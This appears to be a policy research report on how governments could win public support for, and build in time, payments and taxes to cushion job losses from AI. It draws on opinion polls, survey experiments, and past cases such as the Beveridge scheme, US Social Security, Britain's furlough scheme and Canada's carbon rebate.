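Basic income can win majority support, but it tends to lose when people compare it with alternatives. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, tested it in July 2026 alongside other uses for a tax on AI companies. The Western Journal, a conservative site, published an opinion article about a poll by Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, describes how 12,000 Americans responded when Blue Rose asked them to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 2023.

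| Survey | How the choice was put | How basic income did |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | One of several programmes that a tax on AI companies could fund | 59% in favour, against 70% for expanded unemployment insurance and 74% each for job training and job creation |
| Rasmussen and Heartland | A tax on technology companies to pay every American, including those who keep their jobs | 62% in favour |
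| Blue Rose, in Ramamurti | Basic income or a government jobs guarantee | Lost to the jobs guarantee overall; consistent Democratic voters leaned towards basic income |
| Hatz and colleagues | Local policymakers' views on a list of AI policies | The only policy to meet strong opposition; 76% backed retraining |

The Rasmussen figure is useful because the sponsor had no wish to find support for a new welfare programme. It suggests that the majority in the Data for Progress poll is not just a result of friendly wording. In both questions, however, technology companies pay, whereas a general basic income would probably cost ordinary taxpayers something too. At 59 per cent, losing one supporter in six would end the majority.

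Ramamurti concludes that Americans value work for its own sake. Fewer than 30 per cent, even among younger people and non-voters, liked the idea of AI taking over most work so that they could pursue their interests. The question was hypothetical, and people who have lost a job and can't find another may answer differently. Still, the result suggests that, given present opinion, a government should expect less resistance to paid public work than to unconditional payments. A poll for Working Families Power, a progressive organising group, found the same preference. According to The New Republic, working-class respondents wanted a large retraining programme, partly funded by a tax on big companies that replace workers with AI.

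Support for a basic income also depends on the argument made for it. *Basic Income Is More Than a Left-versus-Right Debate* (Mureithi, 2026), written for a network that promotes the policy, describes an experiment in which 2,024 US adults read different arguments for it. Among people who valued equality, a message about giving everyone a fairer opportunity raised support in both parties and among independents. However, only ten Republicans in the sample valued equality strongly, too few to draw conclusions about Republicans. A message about helping traditional single-income families had no reliable effect, even on people who cared about such families.

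### What people will trade for jobs

In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues used a conjoint experiment to study how much weight people give to job losses, which polls about a single policy don't show. They presented 6,000 people in the United States and Canada with scenarios involving either generative AI or offshoring (moving work to other countries), and varied the effects on jobs and prices.

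In every scenario, price changes mattered to respondents at least as much as changes in employment. People, especially Democrats, also preferred AI to offshoring, though Republicans and Canadians were more mixed. Magistro and colleagues studied reactions to the shock, so their results apply to policy only indirectly. Still, if AI makes goods cheaper while it removes jobs, the public may be less angry than a government expects. A tax that companies can pass on in their prices could also lose support faster than one they can't.

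*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports an 11-country survey that gives jobs more prominence. Researchers at three European universities and a Korean research institute designed the survey and put it to 24,493 people in 2024 and 2025. Majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent watchdog for generative AI. Support was highest in Britain, at more than 80 per cent, and lowest in Italy and South Korea, at about 60 per cent. A watchdog is easy to support because it has no obvious cost to respondents.

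Respondents also said how strictly governments should regulate AI at work under different assumptions about employment. They wanted the strictest rules when companies cut jobs without making extra profit, and much looser rules when new jobs appeared as well. Surprisingly, they objected less to job cuts that raised profits, perhaps because that wealth could be shared out. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the assumptions about jobs shifted opinion across the political spectrum, including among supporters of the radical right.

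Fear of AI may raise support for regulation without raising support for redistribution, so a government cannot assume that frightened workers will ask for income support. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos changed the workers' support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but had no effect on their support for traditional redistribution.

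### From an answer to a signature

In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), and gave them a chance to act on their answers. The Province of Bolzano in Italy funded the work, and the researchers registered their plan before collecting the data.

Participants were randomly assigned to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the statements. At the end, those who had chosen a petition could follow a link to sign it on Change.org.

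Among people who had read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent said they would sign a petition. Across the whole sample, almost 43 per cent (about 4,900 people) said they would sign and about 3 per cent (about 340) did, or about one signature for every fourteen promised. The balanced petition received 52 per cent of the signatures and the pessimistic one 36 per cent, so the signers were not mainly people who wanted AI restrained whatever the consequences.

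Battiston and colleagues point out that 3 per cent of the US population would amount to 6.8 million signatures. But that figure assumes every American would take the same survey and receive the same link, so it is better to treat it as an upper limit. The gap between promising to sign and signing reflects both people's weak commitment on AI and the nuisance of signing any petition. Offering the same respondents a petition on health care or pensions would help to separate the two.

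The political statements had modest effects on opinion. Demand for intervention rose by 6.7 percentage points after the pessimistic statement and 4.0 points after the balanced one, and fell by 2.6 points after the optimistic one. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's willingness to sign by about 3 points, and no statement increased engagement. Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a party issue shifts policy preferences but makes people less likely to mobilise. They collected their data well before the political arguments of 2026, and people who have since seen colleagues lose jobs might respond more strongly.

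### Signs that support is too shallow to rely on

Many people choose "not sure" when a pollster offers it. In Verasight's June poll, 89 per cent backed independent review of powerful AI systems on a question without that option. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that on other questions in the same poll, 33 per cent said they lacked the information to judge the industry's own proposals. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56 per cent said they didn't know the situation well enough. Pollsters should repeat any forced-choice question with a "not sure" option.

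Support may also shrink when a proposal is listed alongside others. In another June poll, reported in *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), Verasight gave 1,000 adults seven ideas and let them tick as many as they liked. Only 39.9 per cent ticked the most popular, a tax on AI companies and data centres that would pay a dividend to all Americans. Another 37.3 per cent ticked retraining, and just 8.7 per cent wanted policymakers to do nothing. People leave boxes blank for many reasons, so the figures for the proposals understate approval, but they are a better guide to what people would ask for unprompted.

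Public support for a policy is more secure when people prefer it to every alternative they are offered. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and a series of alternatives, and the standards won each time (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). None of these surveys tested a windfall tax or a public stake in a comparable way.

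Support for public ownership may change when a poll question uses a near-synonym. Weeks after the 69 per cent result, the newsletter Opinion Today (2026) carried a CNBC report that voters were wary of government ownership in companies. The Trump administration was taking equity stakes at the time. People may like a fund that belongs to "the American public" and dislike one that belongs to "the government", although the two could be legally identical. Opponents would use the second phrase, so a ministry should poll with it.

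Respondents' knowledge is another guide to how firm their support is. Only 24 per cent of the people in Battiston and colleagues' study knew that language models work by prediction, and about 12 per cent gave a roughly correct figure for the number of industrial robots per worker in their country. People can hold firm views on taxes without understanding the technology, but supporters who can't say who would pay for a measure, or whether they would themselves, have not yet considered the strongest reason to oppose it. Pollsters can ask supporters both questions and compare their answers with the draft law.

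Finally, people may agree with a policy but not care much about it. Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it was rising faster than any other. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported on Blue Rose's polling with the line that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. Both can be true if those issues ranked even lower. Planners mainly need to know whether the issue would change anyone's vote. Battiston and colleagues cite work by Borwein and others in which job losses from AI and automation won fewer votes for candidates who promised to protect workers than job losses from offshoring did.

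## Estimating how much lead time is needed

A government that has majority support for a measure still has to set up payments or taxes that work. The lead time is therefore easiest to estimate as three separate periods.

The persuasion period runs from the first serious public argument for a measure until enough voters and legislators accept it for a government to act. The legislative period runs from the decision to act until officials have the legal power to spend or collect money. The delivery period runs from the first work on records, offices and software until the right sum reaches the right household, or until the first tax payment arrives.

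The total lead time depends on how much the tasks overlap. Suppose persuading the public takes 12 months, passing legislation takes 14 and building a delivery system takes 24. If the tasks are done one after another, the lead time is 50 months. If all three start on the same day, it is 24 months, the length of the longest task. Few governments will build a payment system for a law that may never pass, so most real cases fall in between.

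### Britain after the Beveridge Report

In June 1941 the British government appointed a committee of civil servants, under the economist William Beveridge, to survey the country's social insurance schemes. *Social Insurance and Allied Services* (Beveridge, 1942) described a system that had grown piecemeal since 1897. A married man with two children received 38 shillings a week if he lost his job, but only 18 if he then fell ill. Beveridge proposed insuring everyone against sickness, unemployment and old age through a single flat-rate contribution, alongside free medical care. The government published the report on 2 December 1942.

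The public needed little persuading. In a survey completed on 15 November, two weeks before publication, the British Institute of Public Opinion asked people about a state scheme that would pay £2 a week to a single adult or married couple during sickness or unemployment, and told them they might have to pay more insurance. Seventy per cent were in favour and 16 per cent against, according to *Results of a survey by the British Institute of Public Opinion* (1942), an internal record of the Home Intelligence Division, which monitored wartime morale. Almost all the opponents either said they couldn't afford a larger contribution or thought the state should bear the whole cost.

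Mass Observation, a social research organisation, asked people about social services in the spring of 1942 and again a week before the Beveridge Report was published. The Spectator's *The Public and Beveridge* reported that Mass Observation found no significant change in opinion. The Beveridge Report then changed what people asked for. By 21 December many were suggesting Beveridge's measures unprompted, and they often praised the principle that a scheme should cover everyone, which very few had mentioned in the earlier inquiries.

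After publication, the institute found that 95 per cent of the public had heard of the report and 88 per cent welcomed free medical services. The National Archives' *Survey on the Beveridge Report* describes "overwhelming agreement" that the plan should go ahead, without giving a number. MyLearning, a teaching site, puts support at 86 per cent, citing the same institute. Far fewer people believed the government would carry out the plan.

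They had reason to doubt it. The Chancellor of the Exchequer had called the plan an impracticable financial commitment and wanted to delay publication. In February 1943 ministers told Parliament that they would not implement the plan immediately. A poll at the end of that month found 29 per cent satisfied with the government's attitude and 47 per cent dissatisfied, according to the Home Intelligence Division's *A British Institute of Public Opinion result* (1943). A majority was satisfied only in the upper social group.

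Public knowledge then faded while ministers waited. When the institute asked people in April 1944 what the report was about, many gave vague answers such as "social security for all", and 27 per cent gave no usable answer. Only 20 per cent expected the government to accept most of the report. The Ministry of Information's *Public Feeling About the Beveridge Proposals* (1944) attributes the lack of discussion partly to war-weariness and disillusionment about the peace. A government that wins people over early may therefore have to explain the details again before it acts.

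The same survey asked how soon after Germany's defeat the scheme could start. Fifty-three per cent of answers were two years or less, and 75 per cent were three years or less. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the scheme started on 5 July 1948, three years and two months later. Fifty-seven per cent said they would wait longer if the government raised benefits in the meantime. The ministry warned that the question about waiting was badly phrased, since some people may have thought the offer was better than Beveridge's plan.

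Persuasion took 32 months, from the publication of the Beveridge Report to July 1945, when the Labour Party won the election on a promise to act. Parliament passed the National Insurance Act about a year later, and officials then took 23 months to prepare for the start. Even family allowances, a much simpler payment, took almost 14 months to start after becoming law. The war explains some of these delays, because the government had little money or staff to spare. It probably also made people more willing to share risks, so a peacetime government could expect faster administration but a less willing public.

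### Social Security's quick law and slow pensions

President Franklin Roosevelt promised Congress a social insurance plan on 8 June 1934 and set up the Committee on Economic Security three weeks later. He sent its proposals to Congress on 17 January 1935 and signed the Social Security Act on 14 August. Price (1985), in *Fifty Years Ago*, points out that the committee and Congress each took about half of the 14 months.

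Public persuasion had begun much earlier. American academics had published books on social insurance since 1910, and more than 20 countries already had national systems. DeWitt (2010) recounts in *The Development of Social Security in America* that 30 states had old-age pensions by 1935, but these reached only about 3 per cent of older people and paid an average of $19.50 a month. The Depression, which began in 1929, made old-age poverty hard to ignore. Millions backed the Townsend Plan, which promised $200 a month to everyone aged 60 or over at a time when the average worker earned about $100 a month. Roosevelt told his labour secretary that Congress could not withstand the pressure without a workable alternative.

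Most members of Congress paid little attention to the national pension now called Social Security. They argued mainly about two other parts of the Social Security Act, unemployment insurance and federal grants for state pensions. The national pension was the largest measure in the Act and the slowest to pay out, and it passed partly because it came with help that people wanted straight away.

Senator Huey Long blocked funding for the new Social Security Board by filibustering on an unrelated matter until the session closed. Officials got round this by funding the board as a research project of the federal relief agency. Employers and workers began paying the tax in January 1937, and the government made its first one-off payments that month, according to the Social Security Administration's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The 1935 Act set the first monthly pensions for January 1942, but in 1939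 Congress amended it to start them in January 1940.

The first monthly pension came five years and seven months after Roosevelt's promise, by coincidence the same interval as between the Beveridge Report and the start of the British scheme. Much of the American wait was deliberate, because pensions depended on wages earned after 1936 and workers had to build up a record before they could draw anything. A payment from general taxation would not need this stage. Federal grants for state-run pensions avoided it too, by covering half of each payment, up to $15 a month per person.

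### Furlough in a month

On 20 March 2020 the British government promised to pay 80 per cent of the wages of workers whose employers put them on temporary leave, up to £2,500 a month each. Employers could claim from 20 April. The National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) reports that the tax office, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), built the software in four weeks, compared with the 18 to 21 months its major IT projects normally take. HMRC paid 99.5 per cent of claims within six working days, and the scheme supported 8.9 million jobs at its peak in May.

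The public accepted the scheme so quickly for reasons mostly specific to the pandemic. The government was ordering businesses to close, so nobody could blame workers for being idle. The money went through employers to people who formally kept their jobs, which made it look less like welfare. People expected the scheme to be temporary, and because the Treasury borrowed the money, no group had to pay up front. A similar scheme after an AI shock would probably have few of these advantages. Employers would be choosing to cut the jobs, many of the jobs would not come back, and any tax on AI companies would immediately create opponents.

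The furlough scheme could pay people quickly in 2020 because employers were already reporting their employees' pay to HMRC through PAYE, the system of deducting income tax from wages, which began in 1944. Only people on those records could qualify.

British officials had no economic plan for a pandemic, so they used contingency plans for bank rescues, draft work on wage subsidies and lessons from German officials. The auditors compared Britain with nine other countries and found that most had introduced support faster. Eight of the nine already had schemes they could adapt.

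The law came in stages while the programmers worked. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act on 25 March, and the Treasury used it to issue a formal direction to HMRC on 15 April, five days before the scheme opened. Officials skipped the usual business case and detailed cost-benefit analysis.

This speed left people without support and led to fraud and error. As many as 2.9 million people did not qualify, and about 1.3 million of them missed out because of gaps in tax records. They included short-term contractors between jobs, people who had recently become self-employed, and company directors who paid themselves in dividends. HMRC did not get the legal power to recover overpayments until July, and it could not hire extra staff to chase them because recruiting and training would have taken up to 18 months. The National Audit Office's 2022 follow-up audit, *Delivery of employment support schemes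 in response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, concluded that the schemes had protected jobs but that haste had led to significant fraud and error. It estimated these at £4.5 billion out of £96.9 billion, or nearly 5 per cent, according to the Evening Times.

| Case | Persuading | Legislating | Building delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beveridge's insurance scheme | 32 months from publication, mostly spent waiting for a willing government | 12 months, to August 1946 | 23 months, to July 1948 |
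| US Social Security pensions | About 19 years of advocacy, then five years of the Depression | 14 months, to August 1935 | 53 months, to January 1940, partly by design |
| British furlough scheme | Days | 5 days for the Act, 26 for the Treasury's direction | 31 days, using existing payroll records |

### Whether early warning speeds up persuasion

If fear of a coming shock made people more willing to accept large measures, a government could build support for them faster by publicising forecasts. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 by randomly assigning 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and the fourth read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when jobs would disappear, said how worried they were and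 gave their views on policies such as basic income, retraining and limits on automation.

The forecasts had no effect on policy preferences. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the forecasts taken together increased concern about unemployment caused by technology, but nearer dates did not generally increase it more than distant ones. The university's news article, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says that nearer dates made people slightly more anxious, but that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable.

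With about 610 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of around five percentage points on a yes-or-no question. It also tested only one short text, and it took place before white-collar job losses were regularly in the news. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic and explicitly political statement had more effect, raising demand for intervention. Together, the two experiments suggest that arguing for a particular response works better than warning that the shock is close, although neither followed people long enough to show whether the effect lasts.

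Losing a job changes people's views much more than reading about job losses does. *Explaining Social Policy Preferences* (Margalit, 2013) surveyed the same national sample of Americans over four years, beginning before the 2008 financial crisis, and compared people's views before and after they lost work. Those who lost their jobs became much more supportive of welfare spending. The increase was larger among Republicans than among Democrats, so their views moved closer together. The increase faded soon after people found new jobs, according to Margalit's summary for the London School of Economics. Support among the public as a whole fell during the first four years of the downturn, when the government's deficit was a major political issue.

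Hardship among the unemployed may not shift a national majority. If unemployment rises by 5.5 points and every newly unemployed person switches from opposing a measure to supporting it, support in the labour force rises by 5.5 points. The real effect would be smaller, because not everyone who lost a job in Margalit's study changed their mind. More people lose jobs during a downturn than are unemployed at any one time, but those who find new work tend to return to their old views.

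Displaced workers' support for welfare may last longer after an AI shock if they can't find comparable jobs, because in Margalit's study support faded only when people returned to work. Support may also rise among people who keep their jobs if they see the shock as shared. *COVID-19 Labor Market Protection and Support for the Welfare State* (Zola, 2024) found that German workers in general became more supportive of a decent standard of living for the unemployed at the start of the pandemic, and that support rose more among those who lost jobs. That increase was also temporary.

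Legislators have hardly begun to discuss compensation. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find and classify the 5,317 speeches about AI and work, and checked its coding against 728 human judgements. Promoting and investing in AI made up 55.2 per cent of the responses speakers proposed, regulation and restriction 21.8 per cent, and training 20.6 per cent. Compensation, which included unemployment insurance, redistribution, shorter working hours and basic income, made up 2.3 per cent.

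The study assigned each speech at most two responses, which implies that speakers proposed compensation fewer than 250 times in 33 parliaments over 40 months. It counted robot taxes as regulation, so this figure leaves out some interest in making companies pay. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to favour promoting AI, so the politicians best placed to begin legislating have shown little interest in compensation. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the losers from AI may not yet be numerous or settled enough to organise. Speeches are an imperfect guide to what ministries are drafting, and the data end before the worst job figures of late 2026.

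### Hall's two-point hypothesis

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), Stanford political economist Andrew Hall predicts a populist backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. By backlash he means demands for specific, punitive policies, beyond the anxiety that polls already record. He says he is speculating and calls the two-point figure arbitrary.

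Hall's reasoning is about elections. Recent estimates suggest that each one-point rise in unemployment lowers the vote share of the sitting US president's party by about one point. Losing two points would have been enough to turn Donald Trump's 2024 win into a loss. Hall argues that the political effect can spread well beyond the unemployed, because people judge the economy by what happens to their friends, neighbours and others like them.

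This reasoning has several weaknesses. The vote estimates come from downturns in which output fell as unemployment rose, whereas in the scenario Hall takes from the AI companies, jobs disappear while the economy grows. A two-point change matters most in a close election, so the threshold is a better guide to when politicians would lose office than to when voters would get angry. People must also blame AI, and employers' explanations for their layoffs have been too inconsistent to settle that. Some punitive proposals have also appeared before the threshold was reached. Hall wrote in May 2026 that no bill yet took populist action against mass displacement, but by June Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to transfer half the shares of AI companies to the public.

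The hypothesis is still useful because it gives the government a date to work towards, though there will be less time if the true threshold is lower. Hall cites a survey in which economists, asked to assume rapid AI progress, forecast US unemployment of 6 per cent in 2030. That is two points above the rate in November 2026, so on his hypothesis even this fairly mild scenario could bring a backlash.

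### Eighteen months from 4.5 to 10 per cent

Suppose unemployment climbs evenly from 4.5 per cent to 10 per cent in 18 months, or about 0.306 points a month. It would have risen two points, to 6.5 per cent, after about six and a half months. In the United States, with a labour force of about 170 million, some 3.4 million more people would be out of work by then than at the start, and 9.4 million more than at the start after 18 months.

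This path is severe but has a precedent. US unemployment rose from 5 per cent in April 2008 to 10 per cent in October 2009, passing the two-point mark in December 2008, after eight months. Recession research cited by AI Frontiers suggests that job losses may come faster at the start. If 90 per cent of the 5.5-point rise came in the first 12 months, unemployment would reach the two-point mark in just under five months.

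The table below optimistically assumes that work starts on the day unemployment begins to rise. Official figures for each month come out the following month, and few ministers would act on one or two bad readings, so three months could easily pass before anyone recognised the trend.

| Task, with its time in a past case | Finished after | Unemployment by then |
|---|---|---|
| Wage support on existing payroll records (furlough) | 1 month | 4.8% |
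| Small IT project at the British tax office | 8 to 13 months | 6.9% to 8.5% |
| Drafting and passing a major new law (US Social Security) | 14 months | 8.8% |
| Preparing a simple payment after its law has passed (family allowances) | 14 months | 8.8% |
| Major IT project at the tax office | 18 to 21 months | 10% |
| Preparing national insurance after its law has passed (Britain) | 23 months | 10%, five months after the climb ends |

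Only the furlough-style scheme would be ready before the two-point mark. A government that waited for that mark and then took 14 months to pass a law, as Roosevelt did, would have its law in month 20 or 21, after unemployment had peaked, and would still have to build the payment system. The table leaves out the time needed for persuasion because nobody can estimate it reliably. The public might accept emergency wage support in days, as in 2020, but Beveridge's plan took almost three years to win a government's support, even with most voters in favour.

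### Work to finish before the shock

A government that waits for the backlash can pay people only through systems it already has, so it needs to build or repair those systems first, beginning with the records of who should receive money. The gaps in HMRC's data in 2020 would matter more in an AI shock that came as hiring freezes. A graduate who has never had a job does not appear on any payroll, and neither does a freelancer whose clients have switched to AI. In the United States, the nearest equivalent to HMRC's data is the wage records that employers send to state unemployment offices every quarter, and these miss both groups. Britain's experience suggests that this work takes years. HMRC had planned to start quarterly reporting by the self-employed in April 2019, but by 2020 had postponed it to April 2023.

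Officials also need to build the payment software before the shock and test it with real claims. Even a small software project would take longer than the six and a half months in the example. They also need to have claim checkers in place, since recruiting and training them can take 18 months. A draft law should be ready, with a cost estimate and powers to recover money paid in error, so that the government does not have to seek those powers after fraud has begun.

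Persuasion needs to start with who pays, because that question is the most likely to divide the public. The British poll of November 1942 shows that people can answer a question that includes the cost, and a government can ask one now. Ministers and opposition leaders need persuading as much as voters do. If the main parties have already publicly accepted the principle and the source of the money, a new government has less to reopen. The plan also needs to be explained again at intervals, given how much the British public had forgotten by 1944.

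Legislators can wait to set the payment's size, duration and start date until they know what kind of shock they face. Hall also advises against enacting radical policies before they are needed, but he wants experts to draft and test them years ahead. He expects that a government without good drafts would adopt whatever policy was most readily available, such as a ban on new data centres.

The 1935 Act shows one way to cover the gap when a permanent scheme takes years to build. Congress paid for existing state pensions at once while officials built the national one. A government facing an AI shock could similarly raise unemployment benefit through the offices it already has while it prepares wage insurance or a basic income. It should publish an end date for the temporary payment, tied to the opening of the permanent scheme. Otherwise, people could reasonably suspect, as many did in 1943,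 that ministers were using the delay to avoid acting.

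## Choosing terms the public regards as fair

Legislators can wait to set the size of a payment until they know what shock they face, but they need to settle the argument over who pays and who receives it long before then. People judge such terms partly by self-interest, but also by whether the payers owe the money and the recipients deserve it. The Canadian government failed to persuade the public that its carbon charge was fair, even though, by its own figures, most households got back more than they paid.

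### When people accept taxes on the rich

The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), describe three arguments about fair taxation. The equal treatment argument is that everyone should pay the same rate. The ability-to-pay argument is that the rich should pay a higher rate because each dollar matters less to them. The compensatory argument is that the rich should pay a higher rate to make up for something the state has done, such as favouring them or demanding a sacrifice from everyone else. The ability-to-pay argument fails to persuade many people because it ignores how the rich came by their money. Scheve and Stasavage claim that support for taxing the rich is greatest when the compensatory argument is believable.

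Scheve and Stasavage (2015) examined top income tax rates in 20 countries between 1800 and 2013. They divided the data into five-year periods and controlled for national income, voting rights, the party in power and lasting differences between countries. Countries that had mobilised a mass army in one period had top rates about 17 percentage points higher in the next. The difference was 15 points in a second model that controlled for each country's previous rate. Giving all men the vote did not raise top rates, and neither did high inequality.

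They attribute this to governments conscripting men but not capital, whose owners profited from war orders. In April 1917 Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax. The government announced conscription in May, unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth", and an income tax bill followed in July. In Britain, total taxes on an income of £10,000 rose from 8 per cent in 1913 to 42.5 per cent in 1918, while taxes on £100 rose from 5.4 to 9.9 per cent.

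War may raise taxes on the rich for reasons other than fairness. One rival explanation is that war weakens the rich by destroying their property, but Scheve and Stasavage point out that Britain and the United States raised taxes on the rich as sharply as France, which suffered far more destruction. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) use data on up to 18 countries to argue that mass war raises these taxes only when elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. AI companies have those resources, so a good argument about fairness may not be enough.

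The peacetime effects are smaller. Limberg (2019), in *'Tax the rich'?*, compared 122 countries from 2006 to 2014 and found that those with a financial crisis raised their top income tax rates by 4 percentage points. Public debt led to higher top rates only where the crisis had caused the debt. Limberg (2020), in *What's fair?*, found more demand for progressive taxes in the crisis countries and attributed it to the crisis and the way states responded.

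The best test of the argument is an experiment with nearly 4,000 people in Britain, which Alvarado, Querubin and colleagues describe in *When do people support taxing the rich?* One group read that the Covid-19 pandemic had affected rich and poor unequally. A second group also read that the government's lockdowns were responsible, and a third that the government was responsible because it had failed to tax excess profits. A control group read nothing. Reading about the inequality alone did not increase support for taxing the rich, but also reading that the government was responsible did, in both versions.

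Two of the four researchers are Scheve and Stasavage, so a replication by sceptics would be valuable. The experiment also measured opinion just after people read a short text, without counterarguments. The researchers think compensatory demands failed to change British tax policy because politicians did not take them up.

Public support also depends on which taxes are used. *Public support for tax policies in COVID-19 times* (2022) reports a survey in Luxembourg that tested four ways of paying for the pandemic. Support was relatively high for new taxes on wealth and inheritance, and low for increases in income tax and value added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) conclude that taxes on consumption may become a primary source of revenue if AI displaces human labour, so governments could end up relying most on an unpopular tax.

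An American experiment, *Why do (some) ordinary Americans support tax cuts for the rich?*, suggests that stressing the role of inherited wealth reduces support for tax cuts for the rich. That argument will not apply easily to AI, since many of the industry's fortunes belong to people who founded or joined the companies themselves.

### Who seems to deserve help

People judge those who receive aid as closely as those who pay for it. The sociologist Wim van Oorschot proposed in 2000 that they consider how much control applicants had over their situation, how great their need is, whether they have contributed or will contribute, whether they seem grateful, and whether they belong to the same group as the person judging. In his Dutch survey, control mattered most. He later found that people across Europe saw the old as most deserving, followed by the sick and disabled, the unemployed, and then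 immigrants.

People in different countries seem to judge who deserves help in similar ways. In 2014 the political scientists Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen described a welfare recipient to Danes and Americans. Without details about him, Danes were more generous. The difference almost vanished when both groups learned either that the man had always worked and had suffered an injury, or that he was healthy and had never wanted a job. In real politics, though, newspapers and opponents select the details that suit their case.

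The identity of the people harmed can matter more to the public than their need. In a US survey experiment, Ali found that people were less likely to support redistributive policies after reading that Covid-19 fell disproportionately on Black and Hispanic communities. By contrast, *Pandemic and Progressivity* (Klemm and Mauro, 2021), a survey of about 2,500 US adults, found that those who had lost a job or fallen seriously ill in the pandemic, or knew someone who had, were more supportive of a temporary progressive levy. The survey cannot prove that the experience changed anyone's mind.

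Someone whose employer replaces a whole department with software would score well on control and past contribution. Graduates who never get a first job have no record of contributing, and critics can say they chose the wrong degree. Sympathy for both groups could fade if care homes or construction firms still have vacancies. Offering training or paid public work addresses such criticism better than an unconditional payment does, as the polls on job guarantees suggested.

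One way round these judgements is to pay everyone. Suppose a government pays each adult $10,000 and taxes all income at 25 per cent. Someone earning $20,000 gains $5,000, someone earning $40,000 breaks even, and someone earning $60,000 loses $5,000. A targeted scheme could produce the same result by paying people who earn less than $40,000 a sum equal to $10,000 minus a quarter of their earnings, and taxing only income above $40,000, also at 25 per cent. The universal version looks much more expensive because more money passes through the treasury, but the targeted one needs officials to check incomes and divides the country into people who receive and people who pay.

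The sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued in 1998 that targeting benefits at the poor weakens public support for them over time. In their comparison of rich countries in the 1980s, those that concentrated benefits on the poor reduced inequality less, because their budgets were smaller. Later studies with newer data found a weaker link or none. Universal payments may therefore have a political advantage, but only if people notice what they receive.

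### Carbon rebates that people did not notice

Many economists expected carbon taxes to be popular if the government returned the revenue in equal payments, because the rich burn more fuel and most households would gain. *The impact of compensatory measures on public support for carbon taxation* (2020) reports a Swedish experiment with 5,000 people, in which a higher carbon tax seemed fairer when the revenue paid for an income tax cut. How much the tax cut raised support varied from person to person.

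In a 2022 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, the political scientist Matto Mildenberger and colleagues studied real rebate schemes in Canada and Switzerland. They surveyed the same Canadians five times, before, during and after the federal scheme's launch in 2019, and also surveyed Swiss residents. In both countries, many people did not know about the rebate, and those who did tended to underestimate it. Swiss households receive theirs as a discount on their health insurance bills, where it is easy to miss. Telling people the true size of their rebate raised support modestly in Switzerland but may have reduced it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters.

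The economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre found something similar in France in early 2019, soon after the "yellow vest" protests had forced the government to cancel a rise in fuel tax. They surveyed about 3,000 people on a carbon tax that would fund an equal dividend for every adult. They estimated that 70 per cent of households would gain, but only 14 per cent of respondents expected to. Seventy per cent rejected the policy and 10 per cent accepted it. When the researchers gave each person an estimate of whether their own household would gain or lose, few changed their beliefs, because opponents tended to disregard good news. The people who did change their beliefs became much more supportive.

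The Canadian government meanwhile weakened its own case. It first paid the rebate as a credit on the annual tax return and switched to quarterly deposits only in 2022, while drivers saw the charge every time they bought petrol. In 2023 the government exempted heating oil for three years, which mainly helped the Atlantic provinces and gave everyone else a reason to ask for an exemption. The parliamentary budget officer, an independent analyst, published one estimate in which most households gained and another, counting wider economic effects, in which most lost. He later admitted that the second had mistakenly included the effects of a separate charge on industry.

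The Conservative opposition campaigned on "axe the tax". On his first day in office in March 2025, the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April but kept the charge on industry. High inflation had also hurt the policy, so the rebate's design does not fully explain why the consumer charge ended. But six years of payments had not created a group of recipients willing to defend them. An AI dividend funded by a charge that people see in everyday prices could end the same way.

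### The promise to workers who lost from trade

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to help workers harmed by tariff cuts. A group of workers had to petition the Labor Department, which decided whether imports had contributed to their layoffs. Those who qualified could claim training, and usually had to train to receive extended income support.

China's rise as an exporter tested the promise. Economists estimate that Chinese competition eliminated 2 million to 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. In a 2013 paper, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labour markets and found that government transfers rose by about $58 a person for each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker. Trade Adjustment Assistance supplied 23 cents of that, while federal disability insurance supplied $8.40. Many displaced workers had in effect left the workforce and gone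 onto a programme meant for people too ill to work.

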